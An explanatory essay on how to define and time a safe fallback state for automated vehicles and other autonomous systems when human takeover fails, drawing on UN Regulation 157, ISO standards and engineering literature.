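# Defining a safe fallback state for autonomous systems when human-machine interaction fails

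## Why autonomous systems need a state to fall back on

A fallback state is a condition that designers choose in advance for an autonomous system to enter when it cannot operate normally. Driverless cars need one, and so do uncrewed ships, drones, robots, some medical devices and software agents that act on a person's behalf. They need it most when human help also fails, because the person who should step in does not answer, has lost the connection or gives a command the system cannot use. Engineers tend to call the chosen condition a "safe state", but someone has to prove that it is safe, and stopping, the most familiar choice, is not always safe.

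An automated lane keeping system can steer, accelerate and brake a car within its motorway lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches something on the dashboard display. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs such systems and, according to the United Nations treaty record, has been in force in earlier versions since January 2021. If the lane markings disappear, the car issues a takeover request ("transition demand" in the regulation), a signal for the driver to resume control. A warning light comes on with a sound or vibration, and the entertainment on the display shuts off. The car keeps driving, and the warning must escalate within four seconds. A driver who is asleep or ill may still not respond.

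At least ten seconds after the request begins, the car starts what road-vehicle standards call a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it tries to reach a stable, stopped condition. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre and doing so lowers the risk, it may head for the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car stays there until somebody moves it manually.

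At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 metres more to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The regulation allows the car to slow down during the request but does not require it to. If it does not slow down, it travels about half a kilometre over some 19 seconds with no human in control.

In an ordinary car, the driver is the fallback. Conventional cruise control can switch off when it develops a fault because the driver is already watching the road and can brake or steer straight away. Automated lane keeping deliberately removes the driver from this role. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes a system that "performs the driving task instead of the driver". If such a system just switched off, nobody would be driving, so the UN regulation requires it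 to keep operating throughout the takeover request.

Other vehicles have no driver to take over. The Korea Herald (2026) reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, and that one official expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from systems designed to run without one.

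Another option is to give a remote operator the situations that the automation cannot manage. In *Automated vehicles*, a preprint about privately owned cars, Kröger and Brettin (2026) call this seemingly paradoxical, because engineers built the automation to remove human error. The remote operator also depends mainly on the stranded car's sensors to see what has happened, and the radio link can fail. A good remote operator may well shorten the time a car spends in its fallback state, but the car still needs a state to enter when nobody responds.

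### The older fail-safe idea

Engineers solved a simpler version of this problem long before anybody automated a car. On a train with automatic air brakes, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each vehicle carries its own reservoir of air. A valve on each vehicle keeps the brake off while the pressure in the pipe holds. If a coupling breaks and the pipe separates, the pressure drops and the valves send air from the reservoirs into the brake cylinders. Both halves of the train stop without anybody having to notice the break or send a command, because losing the pressure signal applies the brakes.

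Industrial plants use the same method. In a gas-fired furnace, an electric current can hold the fuel valve open against a spring. If the power fails, the spring closes the valve and the flame goes out. The designer has to choose which way each valve moves when it loses power. A cooling-water valve may need to spring open, since no cooling is worse for a hot process than too much.

Such designs are called fail-safe. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) defines a fail-safe system as one that, after a fault, gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. Both the train and the furnace fit this definition. The stopped train no longer carries anybody, but for these machines safety is usually worth the loss of function.

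Both designs assume that the machine has a low-energy condition (the train at rest, the furnace cold), that it can reach this condition almost immediately, and that being there harms nobody. When all three assumptions hold, the designer can ignore nearly everything about the circumstances of the failure.

Even in older systems, stopping or shutting down is safe only with outside help. A stopped train is safe from the train behind because the signalling keeps that train out of the occupied stretch of track. Stopping is the wrong response if the train is on fire in a tunnel. A chemical reaction that generates its own heat does not cool down when the power fails, so the plant may need a working pump to stay safe.

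The assumption that stopping is safe is much weaker for autonomous vehicles. A motorway has no signalling to hold back the traffic behind a stationary car, so Kröger and Brettin treat a stop in a motorway traffic lane as normally requiring a further move. Reaching the hard shoulder takes time, working steering and a view of the neighbouring lane, and the original failure may have removed any of these. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

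Part of the older idea survives in individual components. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) works through the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car's braking system has the fail-safe state "brakes closed", much like the train's. But a car stopped by its brakes can still be in danger, so the paper calls the stop a "risk minimal state" and distinguishes it from meeting the safety goal. It argues that designers must mark explicitly where safe driving ends and mere mitigation begins.

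### The basic vocabulary

The British product safety regulator OPSS defines a hazard in its risk lexicon as "a potential source of harm". Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. A car standing in a traffic lane is the same hazard at four in the morning as in the evening rush, but the risk is greater during the rush because more vehicles could hit it. A risk is unreasonable when it exceeds the threshold people accept for the activity. The global rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026), but that phrase alone does not specify the threshold.

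A fault is a defect in some part of the system, such as a failed sensor or a software error. Faults are only one reason to fall back, as the motorway case shows, since nothing in the car was broken.

An autonomous system often needs a fallback because it has reached the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions under which its designers intended it to work, including place, weather, speed, time of day and traffic. The UN regulation on lane keeping limits this domain to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car can also leave its domain while still on a permitted road, for example when heavy rain starts and the design does not cover it.

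People can help a vehicle from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, they give advice or permission while the vehicle controls its own movement. Kröger and Brettin describe a German arrangement largely of this kind, in which the stationary car proposes manoeuvres and the operator approves one. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. If the link fails, a parked car awaiting approval stays where it is, but a moving car that was being driven remotely no longer has a driver. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an entry in an online taxonomy of the field, therefore has the remotely operated vehicle begin its manoeuvre once the link falls below a minimum acceptable quality, which may be well before it fails completely. Losing the connection altogether is usually called lost link.

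An autonomous system needs a way to detect when it should fall back. A run-time monitor checks the system during operation and triggers the fallback when the system violates some condition. The closest equivalent in the UN regulation is the "self-check", which continuously checks for failures and any loss of sensor range. After the car starts, for example, the system must have detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer says it can detect. Such a monitor can test only for conditions that someone specified, so it offers little protection against events the designers never considered.

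### Trigger, action, state and recovery

People use "fallback" loosely to cover the event that triggers it, the action the system then takes, the state the system ends up in, and the recovery from that state. Failing to distinguish these stages causes a good deal of confusion.

| Case | Trigger | Action | State | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | The brake pipe parts and pressure falls | Valves apply the brakes | Train at rest on the track | Crew repairs the pipe, restores pressure and releases the brakes |
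| Furnace | The power fails | A spring closes the fuel valve | No flame | Staff restore power, check for leftover gas and relight |
| Lane-keeping car | The driver does not answer the takeover request | The car brakes to a stop, changing lanes if it can | Standstill with hazard lights on and the system off | Somebody drives the car away by hand; the system stays unavailable until a new engine start |

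On the train, the brakes go on whatever lowers the pressure, so the trigger hardly affects the rest of the chain. With a car, it affects nearly every later step. Kröger and Brettin compiled almost 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre from outside sources and their own experience, without claiming that the list is complete. They sort the reasons into failures while the car is within its operational design domain, arrivals at the edge of that domain, and events its designers did not take into account. The list includes flash ice, a failed power supply, a broken radio connection and a passenger who interferes with the car.

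The right action depends on which of these has happened, and where. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser range sensor (lidar) might do best to stop where it is, because looking for a better place would mean driving on with impaired sensing of the road ahead.

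The manoeuvre carries risks separate from those of the state it leads to. A lane change towards a safe parking spot can cause a collision, and braking in lane is simple but may leave the vehicle stopped somewhere dangerous. *Minimal Risk Events (MRX) for Automated Vehicles*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, has developers assess the manoeuvre and the resulting condition as a pair and choose the pair with the lowest overall risk. This seems clearly better than rating either one alone, but it requires estimating both risks, perhaps within seconds and with damaged sensors.

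Confusing action with state also distorts the record of failures. While the global rules were in draft, the engineering body SAE submitted a proposal, *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), on when manufacturers must report that a vehicle failed to reach its fallback condition. In its rationale, SAE noted that the draft rules did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe stop location. Under that wording, a car that braked correctly but stopped across a blind bend could count as a success.

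Recovery gets the least attention of the four. According to Kröger and Brettin, most published work ends at the moment the vehicle stops, and the European, German, Swiss and American rules they reviewed don't specify in detail what happens next. Yet the right recovery depends on why the vehicle stopped. A car that pulled onto the hard shoulder because of a downpour may be fit to leave when the rain ends, whereas one that stopped there with a failed power supply needs a tow truck. Both cars are in the same fallback state, so whoever handles the recovery has to know what triggered the stop.

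### What a definition of "safe" has to settle

Calling any of these end states safe leaves several questions open, starting with who it is safe for. The UN regulation names the vehicle's occupants and other road users together, but their interests can conflict. If a car loses its steering, stopping in lane may protect its passenger but endanger the driver behind. Shutting down the furnace protects the people standing next to it but leaves anyone who depended on it without heat.

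The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that offers the greatest reduction of risk "achievable under the given circumstances", which means ranking whatever options remain. Stolte and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold, under which a state is safe only if the risk it poses is not unreasonable. If every remaining option poses an unreasonable risk, the car can choose the best one and meet the regulation's requirement for the manoeuvre, but still not be in a safe state by their definition.

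A fallback state can also become unsafe over time. Air leaks out of a parked train's brakes, so crews also set hand brakes. Kröger and Brettin similarly point out that traffic changes around a car stopped on the hard shoulder, so the stop may not remain acceptable. If a definition doesn't specify a duration, it implies that the state will last until help comes, however long that takes.

A fallback state is useful only if the system can reach it from wherever it is when something goes wrong. The UN regulation reflects this in one respect: a manufacturer may specify a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre. The quality of the fallback therefore limits how fast the car may go in normal operation. Kröger and Brettin suggest extending the principle by keeping cars off any stretch of road where the manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position,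 even if the car can drive there.

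## What makes a fallback state safe

People who write vehicle standards also disagree about whether a safe state must meet a fixed threshold or only be the best achievable outcome. A car parked on a wide hard shoulder with its hazard lights on probably meets both definitions, but cars often need their fallback when every option is bad.

### A threshold or a best effort

ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines a safe state as an operating mode that, "in case of a failure", carries no unreasonable level of risk (reported in Stolte et al., *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the standard's definitions of the related terms. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".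 Harm means injury to people. A hazard is a source of harm that arises from malfunctioning, which covers both outright failure and behaviour that departs from the design.

The words "in case of a failure" make this definition too narrow, because a car may need a fallback when nothing in it has failed, for example when lane markings disappear. Stolte and colleagues shorten the definition to a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, which applies whether or not anything has failed, including when a car is driving normally. Reschka and Maurer argue that an automated vehicle must maintain a safe state even when no fault has occurred. On that view, a car driving along a clear motorway is already in a safe state, and it needs a fallback when it no longer is.

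The best-effort meaning of "safe" corresponds to the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the word "minimal", the definition requires only a reduction in risk and sets no limit on the risk that remains. According to one of the notes, the condition varies with the failure, the operational design domain and the situation on the road, which can be read to mean that the system should do as well as circumstances allow. The condition may involve stopping in the current travel path, leaving the active lanes or returning to a depot.

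SAE J3016 is a vocabulary. It states that it is descriptive and imposes no requirements, so it does not establish that a system is safe once it reaches a minimal risk condition.

A vehicle can be in a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state, or the reverse. To take invented numbers, suppose people accept a risk of 1 unit for a car on a motorway, and a car in thick fog loses the sensors that cover the neighbouring lane. Driving on carries a risk of 20, changing lanes blindly towards the shoulder carries 8, and stopping in lane carries 5. The car stops in lane because that is its lowest-risk option. It has reached a minimal risk condition, but its risk is still five times what people accept. A shuttle that returns to its depot at walking pace with a risk of 0.5 is in a safe state, but it is not in a minimal risk condition because it is moving.

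### Where the standards disagree

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot see through fog. Stolte and colleagues found that its 2021 draft equated the safe state of ISO 26262 with the minimal risk condition. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, distinguished the two. It defined a safe state as an "operating mode that is reasonably safe" and gave the minimal risk condition its own entry. It also required a fail-safe vehicle to achieve both after a failure, which would be redundant if they were the same. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report. They hold that the minimal risk condition is where the vehicle ends up because of its safety mechanisms, and that the risk there may exceed the threshold.

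The final version of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines fallback as a response by the driver or the automation to either perform the driving task or move the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This definition does not mention a safe state or limit the remaining risk, so it does not settle whether a minimal risk condition is equivalent to a safe state. The limit comes from a separate entry, "acceptance criterion", which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. A developer who wants to claim that a car stopped in a minimal risk condition is safe has to apply such a criterion to it.

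ISO gives several examples of acceptance criteria. A developer might use traffic statistics to derive a reasonable risk of one accident per so many kilometres, or set a maximum number of incidents per hour. For an unwanted steering correction, the developer might compare the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. For a fallback state in which the car stops, a limit per hour or per stop is more suitable than one per kilometre. A stationary car covers no distance, so a limit per kilometre would not restrict how long it may stand in a lane.

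The wording may change again. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) has been awaiting revision since October 2025, and *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025) has been awaiting revision since December 2025.

### Classifying what a system does after a fault

Stolte and colleagues base a classification on the threshold meaning. They start with the set of all faults that can occur in a system and, because faults can coincide, classify the system's behaviour separately for each combination of faults, written *f*. A system with 10 possible faults has 1,024 combinations, including the one with no faults, and a system with 20 has more than a million. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves 20 cases to examine in the larger system but omits every combination of two or more faults.

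For each combination, the engineer asks whether the system is in a safe state and whether it still provides its specified function. The answers give the system's operability, *o*(*f*):

- *o*(*f*) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function.
- *o*(*f*) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but does not provide its function.
- *o*(*f*) = −1 in every other case.

A car that drives smoothly but poses an unreasonable risk therefore scores −1, the same as a car that has broken down somewhere dangerous.

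If the operability is 1, the engineer separates the remaining cases by also comparing the available performance, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, which is what the system should deliver when it has no faults. Performance might mean steering torque for a steering system, or the number of trips on offer for a whole vehicle.

| Regime | Fault present | Operability | Available performance |
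|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | None, since the function has ceased |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Irrelevant |

In this classification, an engine's limp-home mode, which lets a driver finish the journey at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. A car that keeps driving just long enough to park safely is fail-safe, because it doesn't complete the trip. Several other authors call a system fail-operational if it keeps its core function just long enough to reach a defined stop, which would include this car.

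A system is fail-safe only with respect to particular combinations of faults. A single uncovered combination invalidates the label for the whole system, so to call a system fail-safe without qualification, its designers would have to know every combination, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

Their steering example shows how much the label depends on where the engineer draws the system boundary. In steer-by-wire, electronics set the angle of the wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack, and a control unit divides the required torque between them. When motor A develops a fault, a built-in mechanism makes it torque-free, so it no longer pushes in either direction. Motor A has stopped working and is in a defined condition, so taken by itself it has an operability of 0 and is fail-safe.

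The effect on the steering depends on motor B. Suppose the car needs up to 100 units of torque in each direction. If B can supply all 100 alone, the steering is fail-operational, and the rest of the car can operate as before. If B can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded as long as 60 is enough to operate the car safely. If 60 is not enough, the operability of the steering is −1.

If both steering motors develop the fault and stop producing torque, a car travelling at 100 km/h can no longer steer, even though each mechanism worked as intended. An engineer who examined either motor alone would have found its fail-safe design sound.

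A car can also remain safe after its main driving software fails, if another system can take over. In a second example, Stolte and colleagues describe a driverless car whose main software plans both its ordinary route and an emergency path to a stopping place. If that software can no longer keep the car safe, its operability is −1. A separate emergency system, called Safe Halt, then steers the car along the emergency path, using its own obstacle detection to choose a speed that avoids collisions. The car as a whole has an operability of 0, even though its main software is fail-unsafe.

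But the car gets that 0 only if the place where it stops is a safe state. The paper assumes in a footnote that this has been proven, and leaves the proof to further research. The classification therefore helps engineers only after somebody has established how risky each end state is.

The classification by Stolte and colleagues also leaves out a large class of fallbacks. They assume that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state and that its designers have specified it sufficiently and considered all its technical limits, so a fault-free car driving into fog that its designers did not plan for would count as operational. They intend to extend the classification to such cases. They also question whether engineers can divide the problems of a complex system into distinct faults, and they note that nobody has yet validated the classification in series development.

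### Can a stop in the lane count?

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith analyzes the problem using SAE's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to respond to a takeover request. At level 4, the system also performs the fallback, so nobody has to be ready. A level 4 system therefore differs from a level 3 system in that it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

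Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that J3016's definition makes this boundary collapse. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A level 4 system is one that achieves the minimal risk condition by itself.
2. The minimal risk condition is whatever state the particular system can achieve in its current circumstances, which include its own design limits.
3. A system that can only ever stop in its lane therefore achieves its minimal risk condition whenever it stops in its lane.
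4. So every system that reliably stops when nobody takes over is a level 4 system, and level 3 ceases to exist.

The conclusion must be wrong, because the textbook example of level 3 is a feature that stops the car when the driver does not respond but does not consistently get it to the shoulder. The lane-keeping system in the UN regulation fits that description fairly well.

The definitions in J3016 can be used to block the third step of Smith's argument. SAE International explicitly allows a level 3 feature to reach a minimal risk condition in some circumstances, such as when a clear shoulder is available, and says that this does not make it level 4. For the remaining cases, J3016 uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a controlled stop in the vehicle's path after the person has failed to respond or a catastrophe has incapacitated the driving system. SAE assigns this strategy to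 the vehicle, not to the driving system. A level 3 car that stops in its lane because its driver is asleep has therefore not reached a minimal risk condition.

The reply has a weakness, because J3016 also allows a level 4 car to count a stop in its current path as a minimal risk condition. Two cars could be stopped in the same lane with the same lights flashing, and only one of them might be in a minimal risk condition, depending on which part of the car had stopped it. Drivers approaching from behind would face the same danger from both. Smith's claim that level 3 disappears therefore seems too strong, but he is right that "minimal risk condition" is used for two purposes and suits neither well.

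One proposal splits the minimal risk condition into two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can achieve given the constraints in its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should achieve given only the constraints in the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, so weaknesses in the driving system do not lower the expectation.

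Smith tests the distinction on three breakdowns of level 4 cars. In each, the car stops in an active lane, turns on its flashers and calls for help.

| Event | What keeps the car from the shoulder | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The vehicle cannot move under its own power | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | The surroundings | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
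| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | The driving system cannot tell whether the way is clear | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder |

With the broken driveshaft or the blizzard, even a perfectly working driving system could do no better than stop in its lane. After the deer strike, the car could physically reach the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. It should still stop in its lane, because driving blindly towards the shoulder would be worse. Smith does not think such a failure necessarily means the design is inadequate, although he suspects that the car in many such examples lacks enough redundancy. A human driver blinded by the same deer might also stop in the lane, but a driving system can be redesigned in a way that a human driver cannot.

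The expected condition is the minimum that designers must meet. A car that cannot continue should stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A manufacturer who leaves out an adequate backup power supply cannot argue that stopping in lane was the best the car could do without power. The surroundings include people, so a person trapped under the car is as good a reason to stay in place as a blizzard. In a case that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled to the side of the road with her underneath.

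Smith himself raises the main objection, which is that his test requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and that line is hard to draw. He asks whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same actuator. In a vehicle designed from scratch for automation, all the parts may be closely integrated. SAE International concedes that the driving system may share processors and code with other parts of the vehicle. Smith replies that J3016 already relies on this line, since it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle. That is true, but his proposal makes much more depend on it. If a shared power supply fails and counts as part of the vehicle, the expectation falls and the car has done well. If it counts as part of the driving system, the car has failed. Manufacturers would have an obvious interest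 in classifying the power supply as part of the vehicle.

A state can also meet the expectation without being safe. The car with the broken driveshaft does everything Smith's test could require and may still pose an unreasonable risk to the traffic behind it. His test shows whether the driving system did its job, which matters for liability and product labelling. Whoever decides how quickly to send help or close the lane needs to know whether people are in danger, which the threshold test shows.

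Smith earlier suggested ranking possible stopping places instead of drawing a line between safe and unsafe ones. His ranking runs from an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) has since classified minimal risk manoeuvres, with a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the simplest types, but it classifies the movements rather than the places where they end.

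### Whose risk counts

Definitions of a safe state often imply whom it protects and from what. Stolte and colleagues quote one from a framework for testing automated vehicles, in which the safe state is a "condition where the vehicle and occupants are safe". A car that stops across a cycle lane could satisfy this definition even if it endangers cyclists. J3016 covers anyone a crash might hurt, but it covers only crashes. FAME's taxonomy entry *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) goes a little further by including "a collision or other loss", but it doesn't specify which other losses count.

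Where a car stops can also harm people who are nowhere near it. Koopman and Widen cite reports by San Francisco's emergency services of at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Often the robotaxi had immobilised itself to avoid a crash in a situation it could not handle, and an immobile car can block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but that does not show that the risk was acceptable.

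ISO 26262 does not cover the harm to a person waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind a robotaxi, if the robotaxi stopped as its designers intended. The standard's definition of harm includes injury to people who are not in or near the car. But a hazard must arise from malfunctioning, and a robotaxi that stops as designed has not malfunctioned, however long it blocks the ambulance.

Assessing stops one at a time can also hide this risk. Suppose ambulances use a narrow street twice a day and a robotaxi blocks it for half an hour. On average, the stop will obstruct about 0.04 ambulances, which an engineer might reasonably call negligible. But a fleet that makes 100 such stops a month will obstruct about four. Where the stops happen also matters. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco where emergency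 services are especially busy.

### Who sets the threshold

ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts, but the public does not approve vehicle designs. According to Koopman and Widen, car companies generally identify hazards one by one, reduce the risk of each until it no longer seems unreasonable, and then consider the system safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, so a vehicle with fifty different ways of stopping badly could pass if each was barely acceptable by itself.

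UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks. It leaves the definition of "safe" largely to whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the system is safe. That person usually works for the manufacturer or on its behalf. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E instead has a designated authority accept or reject the remaining risk, so it is at least clear who made the decision.

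Regulators can set a threshold after the fact. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts when it finds that a vehicle breaks a specific rule or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It usually identifies such a defect from a pattern of incidents, so people may already have been hurt by the time anyone outside the company learns what the threshold is.

British defence safety practice combines the two meanings of "safe". Its ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") is stricter than a bare threshold because developers must keep reducing a risk if doing so is practicable, even when the risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen warn that the principle can be too lax for new technology, because there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level that the people affected would accept. A driverless car in a long tunnel without a shoulder might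 be an example, since its operator could do everything practicable and still have no acceptable place to stop.

Car companies often prefer to compare automation with human drivers, and speak of a "positive risk balance" if it leads to fewer crashes than an average human driver would have. ISO/TR 4804 (ISO, 2020) discusses this balance alongside the avoidance of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen object to using it as the only criterion, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish. A positive risk balance is a particularly poor test of a fallback state because emergency stops make up a tiny part of all driving. A fleet could have half the crash rate of human drivers even if every stop it made in a tunnel was unreasonably dangerous.

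### The case for a wider definition

Koopman and Widen think that fixing individual terms will not be enough. Their main argument is that the existing definitions implicitly rely on a human driver. Drivers notice things that nobody has listed in advance. They decide not to set out in a snowstorm, make way for emergency vehicles, and are legally responsible for what they do. Without a driver, somebody has to build all of this into the vehicle or its operation. A definition that limits safety to a specified environment is then inadequate, because the vehicle must also recognise when it has left that environment and respond acceptably.

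One proposal is that a system has acceptable safety when it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on another aspect of the system. One constraint would normally cap total risk, and others could concern who bears it. Losses would include damage to property and the environment and "negative societal externalities", and engineers would have to consider patterns of loss as well as single events.

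The argument for constraints on who bears the risk rests on a hypothetical case in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose 100 people die each year on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians, and after automation 50 die, 40 of them pedestrians. This outcome would satisfy a definition based only on total risk, yet many people would call it unacceptable.

The proposal leads to fairly simple rules for fallbacks. A car might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the car's software calculates. A robotaxi might have to avoid a street where another from its fleet has just got stuck. With these rules, engineers don't have to model the whole city, which Koopman and Widen accept that a vehicle safety team usually cannot do.

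One objection is that the definition covers too much. Koopman and Widen's list of safety problems includes robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. That may well lead to deaths, but the engineer who chooses where a car should stop can do nothing about it. Koopman and Widen also concede that designers can't reasonably assess every such risk before deployment, because some relevant requirements, such as future court decisions, don't exist yet. They propose continuous monitoring and updates over the vehicle's life. This is sensible, but a company still can't fully know on the day of release whether its fallback state is acceptable.

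Constraints can also conflict. If the car from the deer strike were in a narrow street with a fire engine behind it, the fire service would need it to move, but people on the pavement would need it to stay still while it could not see. Neither moving nor staying would meet both constraints. Both options would fail the threshold test, but the less dangerous one would pass a best-effort test. Koopman and Widen's definitions do not rank the constraints, so somebody would have to do so for a car in this position.

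They considered keeping the present terms and reading them more generously, but rejected this because companies that want to comply cheaply have an incentive to choose the narrowest reading. The ambulance case supports them, since the narrow reading of "hazard" excludes it. But a smaller change than the one they propose could probably fix this. If ISO 26262 counted any injury that results from a vehicle's stop, whether or not the vehicle had malfunctioned, it would cover the patient in the ambulance, and the rest of the standard's vocabulary could stay as it is.

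## How human-machine interaction fails and when the fallback should begin

A system that relies on a person must give that person a chance to help, but it must stop waiting while it can still reach a safe state alone. Human help can fail in five ways, and the system can observe only part of each.

| Failure | Example | What the system can observe | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does not respond | A driver has fallen asleep on the motorway | No steering or pedal input, perhaps closed eyes or an empty seat | Whether the person is asleep, ill, distracted or unaware of the warning |
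| The person responds too late or wrongly | A startled driver steers towards a car in the next lane | When the input came, how strong it was and perhaps where the driver was looking | Whether the driver meant it and understands the situation |
| Nobody can reach the person | A remotely driven shuttle loses its radio link in an underpass | Missing messages or falling signal quality | Whether the operator has noticed or has already sent a command |
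| The person has too many requests to handle | Six stranded shuttles call one operator | A working link and perhaps a place in the queue | How long the answer will take |
| The person misunderstands who is in control | A driver switches the automation off by accident and keeps reading | Its own operating mode and inputs that do not fit it | What the person believes |

A lack of driver input can accompany all five failures. A late response looks like no response until it arrives, and a driver who thinks the car is still driving itself has no reason to touch the wheel. A lack of input can even be a good sign, as when a driver checks the mirrors before steering.

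The right reaction to a missing response depends on its cause. A louder alarm may wake a sleeping driver, but repeating a request to an overloaded operator may only add to the load, and a request repeated over a dead link reaches nobody. Extra signals can help the system distinguish some of these causes. If the operator's console sends a message every second to confirm that the link works, and another when the operator opens the request, the vehicle can tell a lost link from a queue, and a queue from an operator who is still thinking. But no signal can show how soon somebody will act, so the system needs a deadline that applies regardless of the cause. Knowing the cause mainly helps the system start the fallback before that deadline.

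Overload is easy to miss because every component is working. If the six shuttles call at the same moment and each call takes a minute, the last one waits five minutes before the operator looks at it, and a city-wide outage can produce far longer queues. Each shuttle therefore needs a deadline for starting its fallback that would be short enough even if no operator were on duty.

Confusion about control may be the hardest failure to detect. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) describes a closely related case, the silent system failure, in which the automation reaches a limit that it neither detects nor signals. The car issues no takeover request, so no deadline starts, and the driver learns of the problem only by noticing that the car is behaving oddly.

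The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping prevents confusion about who is driving after the driver switches the system off. The car must not switch to a lesser function that continuously steers or controls its speed. According to AUTOCRYPT, the global rules of June 2026 also require a system that relies on a fallback user to verify that the user is ready before it transfers control.

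### The timing condition

The fallback has to begin early enough to satisfy this condition:

detection time + waiting time + manoeuvre time < time remaining before the hazard

The remaining time starts to run when the problem arises, even if the system detects it later. If a tyre loses air for five seconds before a sensor registers the leak, the remaining time is already five seconds shorter.

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) covers about 278 m if it waits 10 seconds for the driver without slowing down. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes about 7 seconds and 96 m. The car needs about 17 seconds and 374 m in total, or 18 seconds and 402 m if it takes one second to detect the problem.

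For a fixed obstacle, engineers can state the condition more exactly as a distance. If *v* is the speed, *d* the detection time, *w* the waiting time, *a* the braking rate and *D* the distance to the obstacle when the problem arises, the car stops in time if

*v*(*d* + *w*) + *v*²/2*a* < *D*

Comparing times alone would be too strict here. At a constant 100 km/h, the car would reach an obstacle 402 m away in about 14.5 seconds, less than the 18 seconds it needs to stop. It still stops just short of the obstacle because it spends the last seven seconds slowing down. Time is the right measure when slowing down does not delay the hazard. For example, if a backup battery lasts 15 seconds, a car that needs 18 seconds to stop will lose power before it stops.

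The same formula gives the longest time the car can wait. If it first detects an obstacle at 200 m and takes one second to do so, it can wait about 2.7 seconds at 100 km/h and almost no time at 130 km/h. A ten-second wait is therefore acceptable only if the car can handle such obstacles by itself during the wait. The UN regulation accordingly requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, including during the takeover request.

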